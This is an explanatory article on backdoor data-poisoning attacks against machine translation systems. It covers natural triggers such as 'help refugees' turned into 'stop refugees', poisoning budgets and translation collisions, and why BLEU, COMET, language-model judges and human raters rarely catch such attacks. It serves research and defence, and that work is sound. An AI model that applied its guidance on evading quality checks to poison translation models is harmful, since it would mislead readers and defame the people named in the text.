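# Backdoor attacks on machine translation and how they leave overall translation quality intact

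## Machine translation, backdoors and the requirement of stealth

A backdoor attack on a machine translation system makes it mistranslate a word or phrase chosen by the attacker, while it translates everything else as usual. The attacker does this by planting false translations in the text the system learns from. For example, the system can then translate a German sentence about helping refugees into an English sentence about stopping them. Researchers have studied such attacks since about 2020, mostly by poisoning systems they trained themselves. The attacks are hard to detect because developers judge a translation system largely by its average quality over many sentences, and an attack on a single phrase may barely change that average.

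### How a translation system learns

Modern translation systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nobody writes dictionary entries or grammar rules into them. Developers supply parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network gives each translation in the data a high probability, given its source sentence. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, write the goal of training in this form (simplified here to one pair of languages):

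$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; \theta)$$

Here *x* is a source sentence, *y* is its translation in the training data, *θ* is the set of parameters, and the sum runs over every pair. To translate a new sentence, the system looks for the *y* with the highest probability under the trained parameters.

The training loss weights every sentence pair equally and has no term for whether a translation is correct. The network learns to translate "Flüchtlinge" as "refugees" from thousands of pairs that match the two words, but if a phrase occurs in only twenty pairs, all with deliberately false translations, it learns from those just as readily. Rare phrases and new names are therefore more vulnerable than common words, which have many honest translations that compete with the false ones.

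Parallel data are scarce compared with text in a single language, so developers add to them by back-translation. *Direct Translation between Sign Languages* (2026) describes the standard case. To train a German-to-English system, developers run ordinary English text through an English-to-German system and add the resulting pairs to the training set. Each pair therefore matches human-written English with machine-translated German. For *DIETA* (2026), an Italian-English system, the developers made about 144 million pairs from news text and another 208.5 million from a general crawl of the web. Because of back-translation, English text with no translation attached can change how a system translates from German. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) exploits this in an attack.

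Most of this text comes from the web, because no other source is big enough. The German-English training set of one leading system from 2019 held 29.6 million sentence pairs after cleaning, far more than anyone would commission from translators. Crawlers download pages in bulk, and a parallel data miner then finds pages that look like translations of one another, matches their sentences and discards pairs that look poor. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, point out that the standard miners filter for quality but do not check for malice. Even the quality checks are weaker for smaller languages. Few people could review Malay-Javanese pairs, for example, and few software tools exist to help them.

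Training practice has changed somewhat since those papers. *CAT-Translate* (2026) describes a family of Japanese-English models whose developers inspected the large multilingual web corpora, judged that most entries contained significant errors, and turned to sentence pairs generated by large language models. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google took a general-purpose language model and trained it further on a mixture of synthetic and human-translated pairs. But synthetic pairs usually start from text that somebody collected, and the models that generate them learned from the web. Developers also still use the older sources. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system for 1,600 languages that is built on a language model and draws on large public corpora, mined sentence pairs and back-translation. Translation systems therefore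 still learn a good part of what they know from text written by strangers, and the attack requires little more than that.

### The vocabulary of the attack

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines a backdoor in terms of two tasks. On ordinary inputs, a backdoored model performs its main task about as accurately as a normal model. On inputs that contain a certain feature, it performs a second task that the attacker chose. The definition also requires that these inputs make up only a small part of all inputs, which matters a good deal for translation. The two tasks call for different outputs on inputs with the feature, so a model cannot do well at both if those inputs are common.

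In translation the main task is to translate, and the second task is to mistranslate sentences that contain a particular word or phrase. That word or phrase is the trigger. The usual way to install the backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds manipulated examples to the training text. (It is not the only way. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov themselves tampered with the training code.)

Xu and colleagues use the word "toxin" for whatever makes the translation false or harmful. A toxin can replace a correct word, as when "help" becomes "stop". It can also be added to an otherwise correct translation, as when "immigrants" becomes "illegal immigrants". An added toxin is probably harder for a reader to catch, since every word of the source sentence is still translated correctly.

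The attack success rate is the share of test sentences containing the trigger whose translation contains the attacker's output. Researchers count it differently, so rates from different papers are not quite comparable. Xu and colleagues count only the exact malicious phrase. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, also require an exact match, which they checked by hand on 36 sentences they wrote for the purpose. Wang and colleagues (2024) translate 100 Wikipedia sentences for each attack and look for the attacker's output anywhere in the translation. A strict count will miss "halt refugees" when the attacker wanted "stop refugees", while a loose count may include translations where the attacker's output appears in a harmless place.

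The poisoning budget is the amount of poisoned material, given either as a number of examples or as a share of the training data. Thirty-two poisoned pairs in a training set of 200,000 are a budget of 0.016%. The same share of the 29.6 million pairs mentioned above would be about 4,700 pairs, which an attacker would need far more work to write and get collected. A percentage alone can therefore make an attack on a large system seem easier than it is.

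### Intact locally and globally

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Xu and colleagues assume an outsider who does not know the system's design or parameters and cannot directly edit or add to its training set. But the developers gather some of their parallel data from the web, where the attacker can publish. These assumptions fairly describe the position of a stranger attacking a commercial translation service.

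This attacker wants the system to produce a targeted, malicious mistranslation when the trigger appears in a sentence, and to keep working otherwise. Xu and colleagues split the second goal in two. The system stays intact locally if it still translates the toxin and each part of the trigger correctly when they occur on their own. It stays intact globally if the attack has "little or no impact" on the translations of general test sentences.

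Their leading example is a German-to-English system with the trigger "Hilfe Flüchtlinge" (help refugees) and the malicious translation "stop refugees". The two German words stand for a family of expressions in which "help" may be a noun or a verb, may come before or after "refugees", and may be separated from it by other words. The table shows the relevant part of four sentences they put through the poisoned system.

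| In the German sentence | In the English output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Flüchtlingen … zu helfen" (to help refugees) | "to stop refugees" | Malicious |
| "Hilfe für Flüchtlinge" (aid for refugees) | "to stop refugees" | Malicious |
| "für Flüchtlinge", with no word for help | "for refugees" | Correct |
| "Einwanderern zu helfen" (to help immigrants) | "to help immigrants" | Correct |

The first German sentence is a question about what the EU is doing to help refugees in Turkey. In the English translation, "help" becomes "stop". The translation is fluent, and many people would believe the EU has such a policy, so nothing looks wrong. A suspicious reader who entered "helfen" or "Flüchtlinge" separately would get the correct translation of each.

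If an attacker taught the system that "helfen" means "stop", the sentence about Turkey would be translated as the attacker wanted. But the system would also mistranslate every sentence about helping a neighbour or a customer, and complaints would follow quickly. Local intactness avoids this by confining the damage to the targeted combination of words.

Networks can meet this demand because they already translate words according to context. German "Schloss" means a castle in one sentence and a lock in another, and a competent system picks the right meaning from the surrounding words. A system that translates "helfen" as "help" next to immigrants and as "stop" next to refugees is using the same ability, but applying a distinction it learned from false examples. However, Wallace and colleagues found translation much harder to poison than the other language tasks they tried. One explanation they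 suggest is that the words of a source sentence and its translation correspond almost one to one, and a few false examples do not easily break that link.

The global half of the definition is less precise, because "little or no impact" sets no threshold and Xu and colleagues do not supply one. In practice, researchers train a clean model in the same way but without the poisoned data, run both models on a standard test set and report the difference. Readers then have to judge whether that difference is small enough.

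### Two attacks that are easily confused with this one

Some attackers alter the input to a finished model and leave the model itself alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this "evasion" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Wallace and colleagues cite an example from earlier work, in which adding the words "zoning tapping fiennes" to negative reviews caused a sentiment classifier to label them as positive. Other researchers, usually with access to the model's parameters, have found altered sentences that force chosen words into a translation system's output. These attacks cause errors only in sentences the attacker has altered, whereas a poisoned model can mistranslate a sentence that nobody has tampered with.

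Other attackers poison the training data to make the whole model worse. NIST calls this availability poisoning because the aim is to leave people without a usable system. Early examples ruined spam filters. NIST observes that developers can usually detect such attacks by monitoring standard performance metrics, which fall sharply. A translation backdoor has to avoid such a drop to stay hidden.

NIST's definition of a backdoor does not fit the refugee example very well because the two differ in where the trigger comes from. In NIST's definition, the attacker adds a pattern to the training examples and later to the test inputs, and NIST calls backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that need control over both. The outsider in Xu and colleagues' threat model does not control users' input and does not need to. Their attack may be closer to what NIST calls subpopulation poisoning, which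 corrupts the model's answers for every input that shares some feature. Xu and colleagues nonetheless describe it as a targeted backdoor attack, and work on translation still uses that name.

### Triggers that people type and triggers that someone adds

A natural trigger is a word or phrase that ordinary users type anyway, such as "help refugees" or the name of a politician. An artificial trigger, such as a rare string of characters, would hardly ever appear in ordinary text, so somebody has to insert it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make the same distinction. In image recognition, a pixel pattern triggers the backdoor only after the attacker has applied it to the picture, whereas what they call a "semantic" trigger, such as a certain combination of words, may already be present in an input that no attacker has modified.

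How far the harm reaches depends on the type of trigger. An artificial trigger causes mistranslations only in texts that the attacker or an accomplice has written or altered. This can still do damage, for example in a document planted for others to translate, but the attacker must act again each time. With a natural trigger, the attacker's work ends once the system has learned the false translation, and any number of users can then set off the backdoor without knowing it. Wallace and colleagues centre their argument on this activation by well-meaning users. They poisoned a German-to-English system so that it translated the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee", a deliberately harmless example.

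It is less clear which kind of trigger is harder to discover. A natural trigger keeps appearing in ordinary text, so someone who reads both languages may eventually notice the mistranslation. A provider can also guess likely targets, such as prominent people, companies or contested political phrases, and test them. But most users of a translation system cannot read the original, so they are unlikely to recognise the error. An artificial trigger may never appear in normal use or routine tests, so the backdoor can go unnoticed until the attacker uses it. However, an odd string tends to stand out in both the training data and the input if someone is looking.

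### Who is harmed, and why quality has to hold up

People and groups named in the texts are the most obvious victims. In their 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues use the example of "Albert Einstein" becoming "reprobate Albert Einstein", but the method could also target living people. Xu and colleagues mention a political opponent who becomes "incompetent". Readers are harmed when they act on what they read. The German word "Impfstoff" (vaccine) might be translated as "useless vaccine", and Xu and colleagues also tested inserting a link to a malicious website after the name of a well-known organisation. An attacker can also use the technique to promote a product by adding praise. The original writer suffers too, because foreign readers will naturally assume that the slur was in the source text. Wang and colleagues note that providers risk damage to their reputation and possibly legal action.

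A backdoor attack depends on people continuing to use the system. Developers normally test a new version on a fixed set of sentences before release and compare the result with the previous version. The usual measure is BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences they share with human reference translations. If poisoning lowered the score, the developers would have reason to delay the release and inspect recently added training data, where the poison would be. Some defences automate this inspection. NIST describes one, built for spam filters, that tests training examples individually and discards any that lower the model's accuracy. A check of that kind would miss poisoned sentence pairs that don't measurably reduce translation quality.

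## What translation quality tests can miss

A backdoor can get past the tests that developers run before a release because the test sentences may not contain the trigger. Even if a few of them do, one wrong word in each hardly changes an average over thousands of sentences. Scoring methods have improved a good deal since 2020, so a wrong word is more likely to lower the score, but even a better method cannot detect the backdoor if no test sentence contains the trigger.

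### Fixed test sets and BLEU

In most test sets the reference translations are the work of professionals, and developers keep the test sentences out of the training data. For many years the standard score was BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. It counts n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words, and for a whole test set it equals

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

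The precision $p_n$ is the share of n-grams in the system's output that also occur in the reference for the same sentence. It equals the number of matches over the whole test set divided by the total number of n-grams in the output. A repeated n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score when the output's length in words, *c*, is less than the references' length, *r*, and otherwise equals 1. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the easy words.

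BLEU gives every word the same weight. Suppose the reference is "We must help refugees in Turkey", and one system writes "assist" in place of "help" while another writes "stop". Both outputs share the same words and word sequences with the reference, so BLEU gives them the same score, although the second reverses the meaning. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, mention among the weaknesses of older metrics that they penalize an antonym exactly as much as a synonym.

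### How likely a test set is to contain the trigger

Xu and colleagues checked the general quality of their smaller poisoned systems on 2,213 sentences from translated talks. Suppose that a trigger occurs in 1 sentence in 10,000, and that the test set is a random sample. Each sentence then lacks the trigger with probability 0.9999, and the probability that all of them lack it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2213} \approx e^{-0.2213} \approx 0.80$$

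Four times out of five, the test set contains no trigger, and no scoring method could then reveal the backdoor. The developers would need about 30,000 sentences to have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger sentence, and few would pay for that many reference translations.

Real test sets are not random samples, so the chance that one contains the trigger can be higher or lower than the trigger's overall frequency suggests. Words cluster by topic, so an article about refugees may mention them a dozen times while most other articles don't mention them at all. For a given overall frequency, this clustering makes a test set more likely to contain no trigger, especially if it draws on few documents. The best-known public tests come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025)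 lists only 14 documents in the English news portion of that year's test. But Kocmi and colleagues collected the news in February 2025, so a phrase in the headlines at that time was more likely to appear than its long-run frequency suggests. An attacker who targets a current political slogan therefore runs a greater risk that a new test will contain it than one who targets the name of a small company.

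### What five wrong sentences do to BLEU

Suppose the test set does contain the trigger, in five sentences, and in each of them the poisoned system adds one word, such as "illegal" before "immigrants". This is a generous assumption, since it means that the trigger occurs in about 1 sentence in 440. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every output sentence have 25 words and let the output be as long as the references, so that BP is 1. Let the clean system's precisions be 0.60, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.145, which are plausible for a middling system. Its score is

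$$100 \cdot (0.60 \times 0.35 \times 0.22 \times 0.145)^{1/4} \approx 28.61$$

A 25-word sentence has 25 single words, 24 two-word sequences, 23 three-word sequences and 22 four-word sequences. Multiplying by 2,213 gives the totals in the table below. An extra word in the middle of a sentence creates the *n* n-grams that contain it and breaks up the *n* − 1 that spanned its position, so the sentence gains one n-gram of each length. In the worst case, all the broken n-grams had matched the reference and none of the new ones do. Each affected sentence then loses no single-word matches, one two-word match, two three-word matches and three four-word matches.

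| n | n-grams before | n-grams after | Matches before | Matches after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55,325 | 55,330 | 33,195 | 33,195 | 0.60000 | 0.59995 |
| 2 | 53,112 | 53,117 | 18,589 | 18,584 | 0.35000 | 0.34987 |
| 3 | 50,899 | 50,904 | 11,198 | 11,188 | 0.22000 | 0.21978 |
| 4 | 48,686 | 48,691 | 7,059 | 7,044 | 0.14500 | 0.14468 |

The new precisions give a BLEU score of 28.58, about 0.03 lower than before. Replacing a word, such as "help" with "stop", lowers the score slightly more because it also removes a correct word, but the drop is at most about 0.035.

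Two clean models trained in the same way differ by more than this, because training involves random choices. *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a score of 25.7 ± 0.2 for its clean German-English models. To lower the score by 0.2 points, the added word would have to appear in about 38 of the 2,213 sentences (1.7%), again in the worst case. Very few phrases are that common, and an attacker would have good reason to avoid those that are.

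Unlike the researchers who study these attacks, developers have no clean model to compare theirs with. The previous version of their system probably had different training data and perhaps a different design, so the scores may differ by a point or more without any attack. Checking only the sentences with the attacked word may not help either, since Xu and colleagues found that BLEU on these tended to rise with poisoning.

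Even a visible difference in score may mean little. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), Tom Kocmi and three co-authors compared many pairs of systems to find how large a difference on each of several metrics has to be before people notice it. The smaller the difference, the less often human raters preferred the system with the higher score. Statistical significance does not settle the matter, because a large enough test set makes even a trivial difference significant. Evaluators therefore have good reason to ignore a change of a few hundredths of a BLEU point, and a backdoor on a rare phrase will usually cause no more than that.

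### Metrics that learn from human ratings

Most evaluators have moved from BLEU to neural metrics, the best known of which is COMET. COMET uses a multilingual language model to turn the source sentence, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and a final layer computes a score from them. Its developers trained it on human ratings of translations to predict how people would rate new ones. It can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference, and it uses the source sentence, which BLEU ignores.

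Amrhein and Sennrich looked for errors that COMET penalises too lightly. They trained translation models in both directions between German and English and generated 100 random candidate translations for each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction. For each sentence, they used COMET to select the candidate with the highest average score when compared with the whole pool. If COMET penalises some kind of error too lightly, the selected translations should contain more of it. For comparison, they made the same selection with BLEU and with chrF++, which counts shared characters and words.

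| Metric that chose the winner | Numbers mistranslated | Names matched, German to English | Names matched, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 58.2 | 53.3 |

The figures for names measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the people named in the translation match those in the reference. The method is rough, since even a second, independent human translation scored only 73.7 and 77.7. The figures for numbers are more reliable because Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatches by hand. In one winning translation, the year a musician left a band changes from 1970 to 1980, and in another the name of the Algerian president Tebboune becomes "Tebboene". Amrhein and Sennrich also retrained the 2020 version on artificial examples of such errors. This improved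 the results, but the winning translations still had more wrong numbers than the output of ordinary decoding.

An earlier experiment at WMT seems to contradict this, since COMET usually scored a correct human translation above a copy with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich explain that in practice, metrics seldom have to compare a perfect translation with one that differs in a single respect. COMET penalizes wrong numbers, but too little relative to other flaws.

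If a clean and a poisoned translation of the same sentence differed by one word, even the 2021 version of COMET would probably give the poisoned one a lower score. But developers see only an average, where a small penalty on a few sentences can be obscured by ordinary variation in the rest. A malicious change to a name or figure is even harder to detect, because these errors lower COMET scores the least. Amrhein and Sennrich's findings concern versions of COMET that are now five or six years old, and only one language pair. They also acknowledge that the weakness may do less harm when COMET scores ordinary output, which contains fewer wrong names and numbers than their random candidates.

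### Challenge sets for metrics

A contrastive challenge set tests a metric more systematically. Each item has a source sentence, a reference and two translations, only one of which contains a particular kind of error. The metric passes if it gives the better translation the higher score. Earlier sets tested negation, antonyms and swapped numbers, but only in well-resourced language pairs such as English and German. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) has 36,476 items that cover 68 kinds of error and 146 language pairs.

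Their items on added text come closest to a backdoor that inserts a word. To make each item, a script removes a phrase from a source sentence, such as "to interesting cities on the Danube" from a sentence about trips in Europe. A translation model then translates both the full and the shortened version. The item uses the shortened source and a reference that also lacks the phrase. The translation of the shortened source is the good one, and the translation of the full source is the bad one because it includes the removed phrase.

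Such phrases are harmless, however, so the items test whether a metric detects extra content but not whether it penalizes "illegal" before "immigrants" more than an unnecessary mention of the Danube. After running the metrics of the time on the whole set, Amrhein and colleagues advised developers to give more weight to the source sentence and less to overlap with the reference, and to combine metrics with different strengths.

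### Current metrics and language-model judges

In 2025, the WMT organisers ranked systems automatically by averaging five metrics for most languages, using each metric's average over the whole test set. Three were COMET-type neural metrics, and the other two prompted a large language model to find errors and give a score. Kocmi and colleagues then compared this ranking with human ratings, and the two often disagreed. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people also rated. Human raters put it well below the best in several of these pairs, and gave it 3.2 points out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic. Systems for that language tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that is easy to miss with automatic metrics.

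Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the high ranking came mainly from the developers' use of similar metrics as a training signal. A system trained that way learns to produce translations that score well on the metric, so the score overstates their quality. The five metrics also gave conflicting rankings for individual paragraphs. For each paragraph, the organisers ranked all the systems by each metric and divided each ranking into tenths. In 24% of cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least six tenths apart.

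Lavie (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, distinguishes between ranking whole systems and scoring single passages. Large language models ranked systems very well, but older metrics that use a reference were better at scoring passages, and all of them had difficulty identifying the exact errors in a passage. Because a backdoor affects single passages, a metric's success at ranking systems is weak evidence that it would catch one. Alastruey and colleagues found a related problem when they compared metric scores with human ratings for their 1,600-language system. The two mostly agreed, but the metrics did not always weight the key words of a sentence as a person would, and they tended to favour literal translations. Both weaknesses matter for a backdoor of the "stop refugees" kind, which replaces one key word in a literal and fluent translation.

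By autumn 2026 some developers had stopped relying on the older neural metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, notes that two of the leading metrics no longer correlate well with human ratings. Cohere's developers instead had GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong general-purpose model, rate the translations without reference translations, with separate ratings for how well each one preserves the meaning and how well it reads. *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes another judge, which scores translations against a written list of criteria. Its developers had ten people score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and had the judge score each translation ten times. The judge's scores for each translation varied much less than the people's.

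A judge of this strength would probably flag "stop refugees" as a serious mistranslation of "Flüchtlingen zu helfen" if it were given that sentence. This removes much of the weakness that Amrhein and Sennrich found, though nobody has shown it for malicious changes in particular. A consistent judge can still miss the same word ten times. The greater benefit may be coverage, because a judge that needs no reference translation can score any source text. Developers could then test 30,000 or 300,000 sentences if they can pay for the computing. But they would also have to read the lowest-scoring translations one by one, because the few poisoned sentences would make up as small a share of a larger average as they did before.

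### Human raters

Bilingual raters are better able than any metric to spot a wrong word, and WMT treats their judgment as final. In 2025 most of them used Error Span Annotation. A rater reads the source and the translation in context, marks each error as minor or major, and then scores the passage, usually a paragraph of about 100 words, from 0 to 100. For two language pairs, professionals instead sorted each error into a category, and a formula calculated a score from the errors.

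Human rating is expensive, so the raters worked on only half of the test set. The organisers chose the passages that the systems had translated most differently, because these best separate good systems from bad ones. If one system out of forty changed one word in a passage, that passage would be hardly any more likely to be chosen. The English texts in the four rated domains (news, fiction, speech and social media) had about 2,400 sentences. If the raters saw a random half of these, there would be about an 89% chance that they never saw a trigger that appears in one sentence in 10,000.

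Even if a rater caught a malicious word, the system's average score would barely change. For translation into Japanese, raters scored about 190 passages from each system, so taking 40 points off one passage would lower the average by about 0.2 points. The organisers' statistical test could not separate two systems whose averages were a point apart (85.8 and 84.8). The errors that raters mark are more informative than the average because they would include the malicious word itself, but a reader would have to find it among many others. For Icelandic, raters marked an average of 1.7 major errors per passage, or nearly 700 per system, and a single "stop" in place of "help" would look like another ordinary mistake.

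Raters also differ in care and judgment. The WMT organisers had all the raters for each language score the same batch of passages, and the correlation between two raters ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. A specialist who reviewed the Serbian ratings found non-existent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors.

For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate nearly all systems and to stop releasing a preliminary automatic ranking (WMT, 2026). Raters would also compare different systems' translations of the same text. This should help against a backdoor, because "stop" stands out when every other system has written "help". Many language pairs would have no human reference. In the parallel contest between metrics, any references would come from machine output that people had corrected or that software had selected and checked (WMT,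 2026). Such a reference could itself contain a poisoned phrase if the machine output had it and the corrector did not notice.

### Test suites for names, numbers and negation

A test suite collects sentences that all pose one problem, rather than sampling text in general, and the result is usually the percentage that a system handles correctly. One suite might check that dates and amounts survive translation, and another that negated sentences keep their "not". (ACES also covers specific problems, but it tests metrics rather than translation systems.) The results are much more sensitive than a general average. One failure among 50 sentences about a topic lowers the result by two percentage points, and the developer can look up the sentence that failed.

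WMT has invited outside researchers to contribute test suites for years, lately under the motto "Help us break LLMs". The 2025 round included six. One used 465 handmade items to test 55 difficulties in translating from English to Russian, and even the best systems made mistakes typical of beginners. Another tested 971 uses of sports terms in translation into Icelandic. Systems that did well in the general test sometimes did badly in a suite. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which human raters ranked best for Russian in the general test, came 13th for Russian in a suite of informal writing from Reddit.

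How a suite is scored also matters. The Reddit suite relied on an automatic metric, and its makers found that some systems gained points by copying a drawn-out word like "mooooorreeee" from the English instead of translating it. A suite that only averages BLEU or COMET over its sentences loses much of its advantage, because a wrong name again counts as one word among many. A suite is most useful against a backdoor when it checks the critical word directly.

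Even a well-made test suite finds a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. If an attacker has taught a system to translate Albert Einstein's name as "reprobate Albert Einstein", a suite of 500 famous names without Einstein will give normal results. A trigger that combines words, such as "help refugees", is harder to cover. The attacked system still translates "help immigrants" and "refugees" correctly, so testing the two words separately reveals nothing wrong. Testing every combination of 1,000 verbs and 1,000 nouns would take a million sentences. Ordinary suites also look for problems that many systems share, such as difficult grammar, whereas a backdoor affects a phrase that the system would otherwise translate easily.

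Researchers who study backdoors avoid this problem because they know the trigger. Wang, He and colleagues, for example, measured each attack on 100 sentences that contained its trigger and used the standard test set only for general quality. A provider has to guess the trigger, but it can list likely targets, put each into several sentences and have a strong model compare the translations with the originals. Large language models have made this work easier, and WMT (2026) explicitly allowed contributors to its 2026 test suites to use them both to create the sentences and to judge the results. Such a list will cover many of the targets whose mistranslation would do the most public harm. It is less likely to include a local activist or a small firm, which an attacker with a private grudge might choose.

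### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers, proves that some backdoors cannot be found by any feasible amount of testing. The attacker trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and gives it to a customer. The first proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker builds in a hidden check that changes the classifier's answer whenever the input carries a valid signature. A customer who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the honest version, because that would require forging a signature. In a second construction, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. This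 construction applies to a special type of model with randomly chosen features, and it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem of finding hidden structure in noisy data, which is related to problems about lattices. Both results concern classifiers built by the attacker, so they don't show that poisoned translators are undetectable. Someone who only plants sentences on the web has no evident way to build a signature check into a translation network. A natural trigger, such as a phrase about helping refugees, also has to work when ordinary people type it, so a tester can set it off without a key.

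## Experiments with poisoned translation pairs

The most direct way to poison a translation system is to plant complete sentence pairs, each with a genuine German sentence and a false English translation. Xu and colleagues tried this on a small system and on a copy of one of the best systems of 2019. They concentrated on two attacks, adding "illegal" before "immigrant" and changing "help refugees" to "stop refugees". They put the poisoned pairs straight into the training data, so their success rates don't account for the difficulty of getting the pairs collected from the web. In a separate trial of that step, about two thirds of the pairs failed to get through.

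### A small system

The small system was a Transformer, the standard network design for translation since the late 2010s, trained on 196,900 sentence pairs from translated talks. Xu and colleagues searched seven public collections, totaling about 105 million pairs, for sentences to use in the attack. They found 15,296 different pairs in which a German word for "immigrant" was translated correctly. In each of three runs, they kept 5,000 of these for testing and made poisoned pairs from 10,000 others by changing only the English. They found only 256 pairs containing "help refugees". They used all of those for testing and made the poisoned pairs from English sentences that another system had translated into German.

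The talks already contained 33 correct translation pairs for "immigrant" and none for "help refugees". Xu and colleagues deleted the 33, which created ideal conditions for an attacker because the network could then learn both expressions only from the poisoned pairs.

The "help refugees" attack succeeded in more than 60% of the test sentences with 16 poisoned pairs, 0.008% of the training data. With 32 pairs, the success rate was at least 65%. Most of the increase came between 2 and 16 pairs for "help refugees" and between 16 and 32 for "immigrant", where Xu and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of poisoned pairs made the attack about five times as successful. Further pairs added less and less, and a rate close to 100% took thousands. An attacker who plants half as many pairs as necessary can therefore achieve very little, and an outsider has no good way of knowing in advance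 how many are necessary.

### Translation collisions

Most phrases that people care about already have correct translations somewhere in the training data. Xu and colleagues use the term "translation collision" for the case where the training data contains both correct and malicious translations of the same trigger. Each correct pair makes the network more likely to write "immigrant" alone, while each poisoned pair makes it more likely to write "illegal immigrant". The trained system may therefore add "illegal" in some sentences and not in others.

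Further experiments repeated the attacks with 16, 128 or 1,024 correct pairs in the training data alongside the poison, to test how well correct translations protect against it. Sixteen correct pairs doubled the amount of poison needed for an 80% success rate on "immigrant". The attack almost always succeeded when poisoned pairs greatly outnumbered correct ones, and almost never in the reverse case. A common word therefore takes more poison to attack than a rare one, and developers can raise the amount further by adding verified translations of sensitive phrases.

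In 2021, Wang and colleagues poisoned English text used for back-translation. With 1,024 poisoned sentences, their simpler method made a system put "madman" before "Van Gogh" in 92% of test sentences. The same number produced "flat earth" only 2.6% of the time, because "flat" and "earth" were both common in the training data. *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) also reports much higher success for triggers that never occur in the clean data.

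The attack's success depends on the number of poisoned and correct pairs as well as their ratio. Xu and colleagues compared training sets with 16, 128 and 1,024 of each, and the attack succeeded more often as the numbers grew. They don't explain why, but a network trained on only a few dozen examples of a word probably hasn't learned to translate it reliably, so it often produces neither the correct phrase nor the attacker's. Another of their experiments also suggests this. When they gave a previously poisoned system further training with four or fewer correct pairs for "immigrant", it failed to produce even that word.

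Predicting whether an attack on a particular phrase will work therefore requires knowing how many correct translations of it are in the data, not just that there is one poisoned pair for every correct one. A developer can look up that number, but an outsider has to guess it.

### General quality and quality on related sentences

For the "immigrant" attack, Xu and colleagues measured BLEU on three sets of sentences.

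| Test set | Contents | BLEU as the poison increased |
|---|---|---|
| G | The standard test of 2,213 sentences from talks | Roughly constant |
| C | Sentences that contain "immigrant", with correct reference translations | Rose |
| X | 5,000 sentences that contain "illegal" in the reference | Rose |

The result on G meets the requirement that overall translation quality stay intact. Scores on this test later averaged 29.6 ± 0.1 across runs with 2 to 8,192 poisoned pairs, so the number of poisoned pairs hardly affected them.

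Scores on C rose even though a successful attack puts a false word into nearly every one of those sentences, because the poisoned pairs were otherwise good training material. They were real sentences about immigration with one word added to the English. The system had been trained only on talks, and the researchers had removed all 33 pairs about immigrants. From the poisoned pairs it learned the German words for "immigrant" and presumably also other words that often occur in such sentences, such as those for borders and residence permits. Learning these words raised the score by more than one superfluous "illegal" per sentence lowered it. When the training data already contained 1,024 correct pairs, the system had less of this vocabulary left to learn, and the scores rose later. Xu and colleagues give much the same explanation for X, whose sentences are also close in subject to the poison.

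A developer who suspected a problem with the word "immigrant" and tested it would thus see an improvement. Worse, Xu and colleagues point out that the developer might conclude that the new data were useful and collect more from the same websites.

However, the improvement is partly due to the experiment's design, which compares a system trained on thousands of sentences about immigration with one trained on none. Isolating the effect of the false word would require a third system, trained on the same added sentences with their correct translations, and that system would very likely score higher on C than the poisoned one. The original comparison is still the relevant one for stealth, because a developer sees only the scores before and after adding new data. But the improvement must be smaller in a large system, which has already been trained on the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues report no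 scores on C or X for their large system.

It is also doubtful how well the two special test sets measure local intactness, that is, whether the system still translates the toxin and the parts of the trigger correctly when they appear separately. Every sentence in C contains the complete trigger, so the attack is meant to spoil it, and C shows whether the rest of the sentence is still translated correctly. X comes closer because it contains the toxin used legitimately, but a system could mistranslate "illegal" in some of these sentences and still gain BLEU points on the other words. Counting how often the system translates "illegal" correctly would be a simpler and better test.

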